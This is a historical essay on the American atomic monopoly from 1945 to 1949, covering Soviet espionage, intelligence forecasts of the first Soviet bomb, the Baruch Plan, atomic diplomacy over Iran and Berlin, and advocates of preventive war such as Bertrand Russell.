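Estimates of the time saved by espionage are not longer because stolen papers could not replace uranium mines or reactors. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only one bomb in August 1949, so a design finished much earlier would have had to wait for plutonium. The spies therefore saved only the time an independent design would have taken beyond that date. Beria's suspicion also made the stolen information less useful. He let only Kurchatov and a few laboratory heads and deputies see it, and made them check it repeatedly in case it was disinformation. Even so, Kurchatov wrote at the time that it let his scientists skip "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

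A year or two looks like the best estimate. That much time would have made a large difference to the balance of forces, because the American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to about 435 in 1951.

### What Hiroshima gave away

According to Gordin, the Manhattan Project's scientists were not sure until about 1943 that an atomic bomb could work. Before Hiroshima, a government considering such a project had to weigh an enormous cost against the risk of getting nothing. After Hiroshima, that risk was much smaller, and engineers who ran into trouble knew that a solution existed. Steury calls this an "incalculable advantage".

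Stalin's decisions show how much it mattered that Hiroshima had proved a bomb would work. Spies had been telling Moscow since 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but the project remained a laboratory effort until two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin made it the state's highest priority. Beria could dismiss a secret report as a trap, which nobody could do with the destruction of a city. The end of the war with Germany does not explain the change, because Kurchatov and Beria made their modest request for 400 people after Germany had been defeated. Fear may explain part of it, since Hiroshima also showed that the United States was willing to use the weapon.

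Before the bombing, Franck and his colleagues argued that if an international agreement was unlikely, the United States might gain more by keeping the bomb secret for as long as possible than by using it. Rivals would then have to work without knowing that the "thing does work", though the group admitted that other countries might already know something about it.

On 12 August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. Groves allowed it to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years. Soviet officials had the report translated and distributed it widely. Gordin thinks that public sources like this one supplied most of what they needed to know about the plants and the order of the work.

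Secrecy could also reveal information, as Flerov had found when journals stopped publishing research on fission. During the war Kurchatov asked the United States for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts. Groves feared that a refusal would reveal the American project, which Stalin already knew about, so he sent a small amount. It helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

### The forecasts

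American forecasts ranged from about two years to never.

| Date | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb | American lead of 3 to 10 years |
| June 1945 | Franck and six colleagues | 3 or 4 years after the first American use or demonstration |
| Autumn 1945 | Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry | 2½ years |
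| September–November 1945 | Groves | First 10 years, then 5 to 20, then probably 20 |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
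| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |

The Office of Reports and Estimates, the government's central team of intelligence analysts, became part of the CIA in 1947. The Interim Committee's figure, which OSTI reports, came after a meeting with industrialists who had helped build the American plants.

Franck's group came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would get a bomb, and for good reasons. They wrote that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. They also thought that a country with a fifth of the world's land would very likely find uranium.

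Groves thought physics was the easy part of building a bomb. He was an engineer who had managed a vast industrial project, and he did not believe Soviet industry could repeat it. His forecast also depended on his near-monopoly of known uranium. This was his best argument, but he could not make it in public because the near-monopoly was classified. Other forecasters also relied on their own experience. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, had met several Soviet physicists and respected them. Many American officers had dealt with their Soviet counterparts during the war and thought them incompetent.

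### Why the official estimates were wrong

American intelligence analysts had very little information because they had no spies inside the Soviet Union. Truman had abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September 1945, and the CIA did not exist until two years later. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the project's exact status was impossible to determine, but that its lack of progress had seriously disturbed Soviet leaders in the summer of 1947. This fits what Holloway later found, but the project was behind a schedule far more ambitious than the CIA imagined.

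The analysts' worst mistake was underestimating Soviet uranium reserves. They relied on pre-war geological surveys and assumed that Western export controls were working. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to make uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of it a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors. Instead of revising their estimate of the reserves, they concluded that the project must be going badly because the Soviet Union had too little uranium for reactors of that size.

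Steury also criticizes the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but that method worked better than he suggests. The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to the Trinity test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just reached the reactor stage, so they added 31 months and arrived at January 1950 for the first bomb. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the same method applied to that date gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The match is partly luck, since the Soviet Union had a stolen design and much less industry, but the American timetable did not push the official estimate to 1953.

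Espionage also cannot account for the whole error. In 1950 the CIA still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies. If the spies saved a year or two, a well-informed forecaster who did not know about them should have expected a test in 1950 or 1951. The British estimate, which predicted a test in January 1951, falls within that range. The American estimate was at least two years too late even after allowing for the spies.

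### How the United States found out

Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, ordered the air force in September 1947 to build a system for detecting foreign atomic tests. An interim version was in routine use by the spring of 1949, according to Burr, a few months before the first Soviet test.

On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had natural causes. More flights followed, and the British sent up their own aircraft after the Americans warned them that the air mass would pass north of Scotland. The US Navy found debris in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington.

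Fission products decay at known rates, so chemists at Los Alamos could estimate the age of the debris from its mixture of isotopes. They put it at a month or less. Weather records let analysts trace the air back towards its source. The air force's scientists concluded that someone had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. A panel that included Oppenheimer endorsed their findings, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had little contact with the scientific work had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

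Stalin had not planned to announce the test. If Kurchatov had met his original target of 1947, the United States would have had no working system to detect the test, and its leaders might have gone on believing that only they had the bomb.

### Acting against an unknown deadline

A government that wants to use a temporary lead has to decide when to act. Waiting is attractive while its forces are growing faster than its rival's, but it also risks losing the lead altogether. In rough terms, another year's delay makes sense if

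gain from a stronger force > chance of losing the lead that year × cost of losing it

In July 1948, an official who favoured preventive war and believed the CIA would have had good reason to wait. The United States had 50 bombs, and production was rising quickly. The CIA considered a Soviet bomb only remotely possible even by mid-1950, so the chance of losing the monopoly in the next year looked close to zero. A year later the stockpile had more than tripled and the forecast had hardly changed, so the official would have had reason to wait again, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb within weeks.

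A better forecast would have helped, but the decision would still have been hard. An official who believed Franck's group in 1946 would have known that the monopoly would end soon, but the United States then had only nine bombs. The sensible response would have been to quickly build more, which a government that expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s had less reason to do.

The forecasts also mattered for ordinary defence policy. Gordin explains that a long monopoly would have let the United States rely on atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army, while a short one would have required a much more expensive conventional force. By 1949 most estimates had settled at five to ten years. Gordin attributes this to the need for a number to base policy on, since the evidence had not improved.

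He also points out that forecasters rarely specified whether they were predicting a first test, a bomb that an aircraft could carry, or a stockpile large enough to matter in a war. These milestones may be years apart. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The CIA was badly wrong about the first test, but 1953 would have been a good forecast for when the Soviet Union would start building a serious arsenal.

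## What did the United States gain from the monopoly by threats and diplomacy?

The United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union through its atomic monopoly. In 1945 American officials hoped that the bomb would make Stalin more accommodating in eastern Europe, but he gave up almost nothing there. In 1946 they offered to give up the bomb in exchange for a system that would stop anyone else from building one, and he refused. The monopoly was more useful for deterrence (persuading an opponent not to act) than for compellence (using threats to make an opponent change what it is already doing).

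### Byrnes and the bomb in 1945

James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, thought the bomb might let the United States "dictate our own terms" at the end of the war and make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe, according to *The Foundations of a New World Order*, a study of how nuclear weapons affected American foreign policy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, considered asking for even more. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how he wanted for a time to share atomic information only if the Soviet Union liberalized its system of government. By September he had recognized that Stalin would never agree, and he urged Truman to approach Moscow about joint control instead.

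Truman received the full report on the Trinity test during the Potsdam conference in July. Churchill told Stimson that Truman had seemed "much fortified" at the next meeting and had flatly rejected some Soviet demands, according to an entry in Stimson's diary published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. After Truman mentioned the new weapon to him, Stalin told Beria that the president was trying to exert pressure and dominate.

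The clearest gain of that summer came from using the bomb on Japan. Japan surrendered quickly, so the United States no longer needed Soviet help and could occupy the country without a Soviet partner. On 16 August Stalin asked for an occupation zone in northern Japan. Truman refused, and on 27 August the Soviet command forbade its forces to send any ship or aircraft to the island of Hokkaido. Fear of the bomb may have influenced Stalin, but his forces would also have had to cross water that the American navy controlled.

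Byrnes tried to use the bomb for diplomatic advantage at the London conference of foreign ministers, from 11 September to 2 October. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria before the United States would sign peace treaties with them. He expected the memory of Hiroshima to win concessions, and had no plan to threaten anyone. He also opposed any talk of sharing the weapon. Minutes published by the Office of the Historian record that just before leaving for London he "begged" Stimson not to recommend international consultation to Truman.

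Paul Avey writes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, took a hard line at the London conference to show that nuclear weapons would not intimidate his government. The conference ended without an agreement.

In October, Byrnes still agreed with Groves that it was too early to discuss international cooperation. By December, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, and he took a proposal for international control to Moscow. The Soviet side wanted the planned United Nations commission on atomic energy to report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byrnes conceded this on 23 December, three months after London, according to the Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945).

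### Was there an atomic ultimatum over Iran?

British and Soviet troops had occupied Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. The Soviet troops stayed in the north. The United States wanted them out and supported Iran's complaint to the United Nations. On 24 March the Soviet government announced that its troops would leave within six weeks, and they had gone by May.

Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. The most dramatic version comes from Senator Henry Jackson, who said he had heard it from Truman. TIME's *Good Old Days* reports Jackson's story that Truman summoned Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, and gave the Soviet Union 48 hours to leave Iran or face an atomic attack, and that the Soviets "moved in 24 hours."

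Truman almost certainly never sent this ultimatum. Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, calls it a myth that Truman created and scholars kept alive. Truman first claimed in 1952 to have sent one, and the White House corrected him the same day. A spokesman explained that Truman had used the word in a "non-technical layman sense" and meant American leadership at the United Nations and pressure through diplomatic channels, according to a statement quoted in an online post, *Did Truman threaten a nuclear strike if the Soviet Union didn't withdraw* (2018). Jackson's version also gets the events wrong, since the troops took weeks to leave. The United States had at most nine atomic bombs at the time.

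Stalin had other reasons to withdraw, including an oil agreement with Iran that he could expect to lose if his troops stayed. The Iranian government later went back on the agreement anyway, but he did not send the troops back. That August, the Soviet Union demanded a revision of the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved modest forces into the region. It similarly let the matter drop when the United States and Britain supported Turkey. Truman had privately decided to back Turkey with force if necessary.

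The bomb may have mattered in both cases as one part of American power. But Stalin cared much less about northern Iran and the Straits than about Poland, Romania or eastern Germany, where he conceded very little.

### The offer to give up the bomb

In January 1946 Byrnes asked his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, did most of the work, and Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March.

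The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If governments could legally run plants that made uranium or plutonium fuel, inspectors would have to catch them diverting some of it to bombs. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own every uranium mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Governments could still do research and run safer power reactors under licence. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what a government meant to do with it.

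The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also planned for the agreement to collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if each government seized the ones on its own soil, none would get far ahead of the others. The report was badly wrong to assume that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. Scientists criticized the idea within weeks, and nobody has made it work reliably since.

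Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made important changes to it. Under his version, private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, so there would be no time for long debates.

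He set out the order of events but was vague about dates. Governments would first agree on a charter for the Authority. One of its earliest tasks would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would then take over dangerous plants in stages. The United States would wait until the whole system, including the punishments, was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones it had and handed over its remaining know-how.

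Gromyko, by now the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed this order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns them, including mines | The authority owns or manages the dangerous plants; private firms do much of the mining and refining | National governments keep them |
| Inspection | The authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | The same, with free access for inspectors and an early survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council, with few details |
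| Punishment | Left open | International penalties, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws; the veto stays |
| American bombs | Gradual transfer of plants and material; fate of existing bombs unclear | The United States gives them up last | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, though still within the Security Council system. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet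 Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

### Why Moscow refused

Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and had started a crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, finds no sign in the cables between Stalin and Molotov that they thought an agreement was possible, or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped them do so. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

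Even a less suspicious government would have disliked Baruch's terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued publicly that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its atomic research and its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have learned what it wanted in the early stages and then withdrawn. The information also had a military use, since international inspectors would have found the atomic plants that American war planners could not locate.

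Ending the veto would also have left the Soviet Union facing a majority of American allies and friends whenever someone accused it of cheating.

### Was the offer sincere?

The Americans behind the offer differed in how seriously they meant it. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was a sincere proposal. Baruch and his advisers cared less about reaching an agreement because they expected the United States to lead in atomic weapons for decades. Truman was interested early in 1946 but had largely given up by the middle of the year, as Soviet policy hardened. After that, his administration negotiated mainly for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start.

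A government that secretly wanted to keep its monopoly would have planned to give up its bombs last, but so would a sincere government that distrusted Stalin and had sent most of its army home, so the order of disarmament does not settle whether the United States was sincere. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Wanting that guarantee was reasonable, because under Gromyko's plan the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

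Baruch's behaviour over the veto is better evidence. He treated removing it as essential, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that this hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed, and if they were unwilling to go to war, a Council vote would not stop the violation. A negotiator who badly wanted a deal would have traded this point for something useful, such as earlier inspections, but Baruch had told the American public that the veto was central and found it hard to back down.

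The US government was probably willing to accept international control on its own terms and content to keep the monopoly otherwise. A more generous offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because Stalin's determination to have a bomb, his hostility to foreign inspectors and the growing distrust between the two countries could each have prevented a deal.

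Still, the Baruch Plan was the most ambitious thing the United States tried to do with its lead. Baruch proposed that the Authority alone should have the right to do research on atomic explosives. If the plan had worked, it would have created something close to a singleton in this one field, and the United States would have given up its own monopoly to get it.

### The bombers sent during the Berlin blockade

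In the Berlin crisis of 1948, the Soviet Union was making the demands. The Western powers had agreed in June to create a West German state, which Soviet leaders saw as the beginning of a hostile bloc that would include most of German industry. Stalin blockaded West Berlin to make the Western powers postpone the new state or, failing that, leave the city. In August, the Western ambassadors offered him talks about the currency dispute if he lifted the blockade. He refused and insisted on discussing Germany as a whole.

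Truman wanted to keep American forces in Berlin and continue setting up a West German state without starting a war. The government placed Strategic Air Command on alert three days after the blockade began. On 15 July it announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain, which had asked for them. Officials described the aircraft as "atomic capable", but they were not. The few B-29s that could carry atomic bombs stayed in the United States on 24-hour alert. Truman set no deadline and made no specific threat. He said that it was no time "to be juggling an atomic bomb around".

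The Soviet Union did not visibly react. Avey suggests that its leaders probably knew the bombers were not armed with atomic weapons, but he thinks they would have reacted in much the same way to bombers that were. Soviet leaders already expected the United States to use atomic bombs in a war, so they learned nothing new from the bombers. On 9 June their embassy had protested about a *Newsweek* article in which the head of Strategic Air Command discussed destroying Moscow, Leningrad and other cities. On 30 June, before any B-29s arrived, the Politburo approved new anti-aircraft defences, mainly for Moscow.

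The Berlin blockade continued for more than nine months after the B-29s reached Britain. Stalin ended it in May 1949 because the airlift had worked. In return he got only a meeting of foreign ministers, at which the Soviet Union confirmed Western rights of access to the city. The Western powers went ahead with creating a West German state.

The bombers therefore did little to force the Soviet Union to lift the blockade. They may have reassured the British, and the bomb itself may have affected how Stalin conducted the blockade.

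### How much did Stalin fear the bomb?

Avey argues that the monopoly made Soviet leaders careful throughout these years, above all in Berlin. They tested minor traffic restrictions for months before imposing the blockade. They chose an isolated city deep inside their own zone, where the United States would have to make the first military move. They did not prepare their army in Germany for an attack. Soviet fighters left the transport aircraft alone, and nobody seriously jammed the radar the airlift depended on. Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the airlift's flights. Much of the food and coal that West Berlin needed still came in through trade with the Soviet zone.

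Other scholars give more weight to Stalin's refusal to look frightened, and some think the monopoly encouraged him to run risks. In September 1946 he told an interviewer that atomic bombs "are meant to frighten those with weak nerves" and could not decide a war. The next month, at the United Nations, Molotov mocked American reliance on the monopoly. Avey replies that these scholars confuse obstinacy with a willingness to escalate.

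In private, Stalin was much less relaxed. After Hiroshima he told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". After the Soviet test in 1949 he said that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tried their bombs on the Soviet Union. Gromyko remembered the Soviet general staff with "their heads in their hands" at the thought of ten or fifteen American bombs falling on major cities. The United States had roughly that many in 1947, which suggests that the arsenal frightened Soviet officers well before it could have defeated their country.

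Avey admits that he has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the bomb when they made decisions about Berlin. Much of his other evidence comes from memoirs, or from remarks that other people wrote down later. Stalin had plenty of other reasons for caution. His country was still rebuilding after the war, while the United States had an economy about three times as large and could not be invaded. He might have left the airlift alone even if the bomb had not existed.

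Holloway's judgement, which Avey quotes, is the most convincing. Holloway wrote that the monopoly "probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force", but also less willing to compromise, because its leaders were afraid of seeming weak. On this view, Stalin acted indifferent to the bomb in public for the same reason, and he and Molotov refused concessions they might otherwise have considered. The monopoly could therefore have made American diplomacy harder, in talks such as those in London, even as it made war less likely.

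### Do nuclear threats work in general?

Four years of one rivalry provide too few cases for firm conclusions. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses a dataset of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it did not. The paper compares how often the targets gave in to states with nuclear weapons and to states without them.

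Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and threats by other states about 32 percent. Nuclear states may make harder demands, so this gap does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They argue this is because a threat works best when the state making it could take what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons cannot seize territory, and using them over a limited dispute would greatly harm the attacker too.

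Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear superiority in the same year. He studied 52 pairings of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. His cases involve two nuclear powers, so they are weak evidence about a monopoly, and a good outcome for one side is not always the result of a threat. The historian Francis Gavin objected that both studies count trivial and momentous crises alike, and argued that close study of a few important cases would reveal more.

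Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset of explicit threats also leaves out any influence that a country gets without making one. Byrnes threatened nobody in London, and Truman attached no demand to the B-29s. If Stalin had given way in Romania because he was afraid of the bomb, the dataset would not have shown it. We know from the diplomatic history that he did not give way, so the omission does little to support the idea that the monopoly won concessions. It could matter more if the monopoly made Stalin hold back in ways that nobody saw, such as by never ordering an invasion.

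### What the monopoly paid for

The monopoly probably helped the United States most by letting it protect its allies without keeping a large army. *The Foundations of a New World Order* reports that the American armed forces shrank from over 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and military spending fell by a factor of about six. In the same years the United States took on commitments in Europe and Asia that it had always avoided in peacetime, including the North Atlantic Treaty.

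James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, called low military spending a "calculated risk". It left money for the economic recovery of western Europe, and he listed the bomb, sea power and industrial capacity among the advantages that made the risk acceptable. Truman would have had to bring most of the troops home anyway, since the public demanded it and thousands of soldiers rioted over delays in January 1946. But without the bomb, he would have found it much harder to promise western Europe protection with so few soldiers left.

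None of this required Stalin to give anything up. He only had to keep out of western Europe, which he may never have planned to invade.

### Why the power to destroy cities bought so little

Stalin had reason to give in to an American demand if

added risk of attack from refusing × damage from an attack > value of the concession + cost of looking weak

The bomb greatly increased the damage the United States could do, but it did not make an American attack over eastern Europe believable. Truman was not going to start a third world war over the government of Bulgaria, particularly when his planners expected to lose western Europe in the first months. Soviet agents had obtained American and British war plans, so Moscow probably had a fair idea of how weak the American forces were. If the risk of attack is close to zero, even enormous possible damage adds little to the expected harm from defying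 a threat.

Stalin had a lot to lose by giving in to American threats. He regarded a belt of friendly states as essential after two German invasions, and his army already occupied them. American bombers could have destroyed Soviet cities, but that alone would not have removed Soviet troops from Warsaw or Bucharest. The monopoly also made it more dangerous for Stalin to look weak. If he had given way once because of the bomb, he could have expected Secretary of State James Byrnes to use it as a threat at every later conference.

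The atomic threat was more likely to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Both governments expected the United States to use atomic bombs if the Soviets invaded, so the risk was real. Stalin could also hold back without losing prestige, because he had never announced that he would attack.

The Soviet Union had the same difficulty in Berlin. It had the stronger ground forces there and could have taken the city in days, but it did not want the war that might follow, so its pressure also failed.

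A larger stockpile alone would not have solved this problem. To make Stalin believe he would be attacked for refusing, Truman would have had to issue an open ultimatum and be ready to carry it out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who thought he should.

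## Who called for war or an ultimatum, and was their reasoning sound?

Only a few people argued for war or an ultimatum while the monopoly lasted, and most of them attached conditions. Bertrand Russell made the fullest case. He wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of armaments, and until 1948 he usually said the Soviets would give way. His argument is coherent, since a large enough danger of nuclear war later could justify a smaller war now. But that war would also have had to end in a quick victory and leave the Soviet Union disarmed for decades, and the evidence at the time gave little reason to expect either.

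### Bertrand Russell

Russell, a British philosopher, had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he never opposed all wars. Blitz explains in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell regarded a few, including the war against Hitler, as necessary evils. After 1945 Russell believed that only a world government with its own armed force could keep the peace, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to one.

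Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates unconditional advocates of war, who say the West ought to attack, from conditional ones, who say it ought to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international controls. Perkins thinks it matters morally whether a conditional advocate expects the Soviet Union to accept, because one who does is not recommending a policy that he believes will lead to war.

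| Date | Setting | What Russell said | Would Moscow give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | An American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Not discussed |
| October 1945 | Magazine article | Form a world confederation, and go to war if the Soviet Union still refuses to join after time to reflect | Not stated |
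| December 1947 | Speech | Build a powerful alliance and tell the Soviet Union to join it or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | Magazine article | Make the threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948 | Private letter | Make the threat, and fight if it fails | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the Western alliance; if Soviet aggression continues, war before a Soviet bomb is better than war after it | He hoped so |
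| 3 September 1949 | Magazine article | Insist on international control, "even to the point of war, if necessary" | He expected Moscow to become more amenable |

The last article came out five days after the Soviet test, before the West knew of it.

In May 1948 Russell wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley. The letter is the only text Perkins found in which Russell clearly recommended a threat he expected to fail. He predicted that a war would leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" and said it would be worthwhile "even at such a price". A few months earlier he had told an audience that the war might be "so short as not to involve utter ruin", and that November he said that a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would end fairly swiftly. So for part of 1948, at least, he described to the public a much easier war than he privately expected.

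Newspapers reported that Russell had called for atomic war in his Westminster School talk, which he denied. He had answered a question by comparing war before the Soviets had a bomb, war after they had one, and submission. Blitz points out that Russell preferred a fourth outcome, in which Western strength persuaded the Soviet Union to accept controls without a war. In another article that year, Russell also ranked a stable division of the world into two blocs above any war, but thought it unlikely.

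Blitz argues that Russell did not advocate preventive war, because he threatened war in order to prevent it. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, replies that he does not much mind which label people use, so long as they understand that the proposal was conditional. He also reports a more serious objection from the philosopher Douglas Lackey, who argued that Russell was demanding the surrender of national sovereignty, and that with a demand that large, a conditional call for war is hardly different from an unconditional one. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union could have kept its socialist system and would have lost only the right to arm and make war. But Stalin thought he needed the bomb to survive, so he would probably have seen the demand as Lackey did.

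Russell's later accounts were inconsistent. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Perkins defends this as a denial only that he had advocated war unconditionally, since Russell had admitted in print two years earlier that he had once hoped to obtain Soviet agreement by threats. After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said he had forgotten his old position, and in 1959 he told the BBC it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war. Perkins suspects he confessed to the milder view to draw attention away from the letter, while Blitz thinks critics had worn him down. Neither can prove a motive, but Russell was certainly wrong when he later claimed he had made the proposal only in private.

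His views won little support at the time. Five American periodicals rejected his 1946 article on the bomb and the prevention of war before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it, according to *Record Detail for 121383* in BRACERS, a catalogue of his letters. Bone recounts that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which he was president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war.

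### Von Neumann, Churchill, Groves and Szilard

The most famous call for an attack is a remark by John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on the implosion bomb. He supposedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and then asked why anyone would wait until five o'clock instead of one. Blitz traces the quotation to a 1957 profile in *Life* magazine, published just after von Neumann's death. Writers who date the remark usually put it in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Von Neumann probably did favour preventive war, but the quotation is second-hand and doesn't include his reasons.

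Winston Churchill lost office in July 1945 and led the British opposition until 1951. According to Blackwell, George Quester's book on the monopoly describes both Churchill and Russell as advocates of threatening war before Stalin had the bomb. Churchill was more guarded in public. In a speech at Llandudno in October 1948, he argued that the Western powers were more likely to reach a settlement without bloodshed if they presented their demands while they alone had atomic weapons. He was calling for hard bargaining backed by an implied threat. His doctor, Lord Moran, recorded more warlike remarks in private, but this evidence is also second-hand. In *The Gathering Storm*, his 1948 book on the origins of the Second World War, Churchill mocked the idea that civilized people "must never themselves strike till after they have been struck dead" (quoted in Jablonsky 2013). He was writing about Germany,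 but a reader in 1948 could easily have applied the lesson to Stalin.

General Leslie Groves stated the principle more bluntly than either of them. In a January 1946 memorandum on the army's future, he complained that the United States was too idealistic. If it were truly realistic, he wrote, it would not let any country make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm and completely trusted ally. If any other country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves was in no hurry, since he expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb.

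Quester's list of advocates, as Blackwell gives it, also includes the physicist Leo Szilard, but his inclusion is doubtful. It seems to rest mainly on his 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Szilard warned that there could be no peace if two powers had the bomb without a political union between them, and that all uranium deposits would have to be controlled, "if necessary by force". He did not propose an attack on the Soviet Union, and an ordinary army could occupy uranium mines without using atomic bombs.

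### The Joint Chiefs on striking first

In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a paper on the wartime use of atomic bombs against industrial areas and centres of population. Over the next two years they considered who should strike first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a February 1947 memorandum in which they worried that a Soviet surprise attack would leave no time to mobilize American industry. They wanted the government to recognize early that a war was "practically at hand", because entering it early would bring important military advantages.

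The strongest official statement came that December from the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, and several senior officers belonged to it or advised it. It concluded that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that the United States had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do it significant damage. Some paragraphs of its report concerned a new law that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack on the United States. The Joint Chiefs put these paragraphs in brackets before sending the report to the White House, and a covering letter from James Forrestal explained what they concerned. The Chiefs agreed that the president should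 consider the change, but said that the decision was a political one for him to make.

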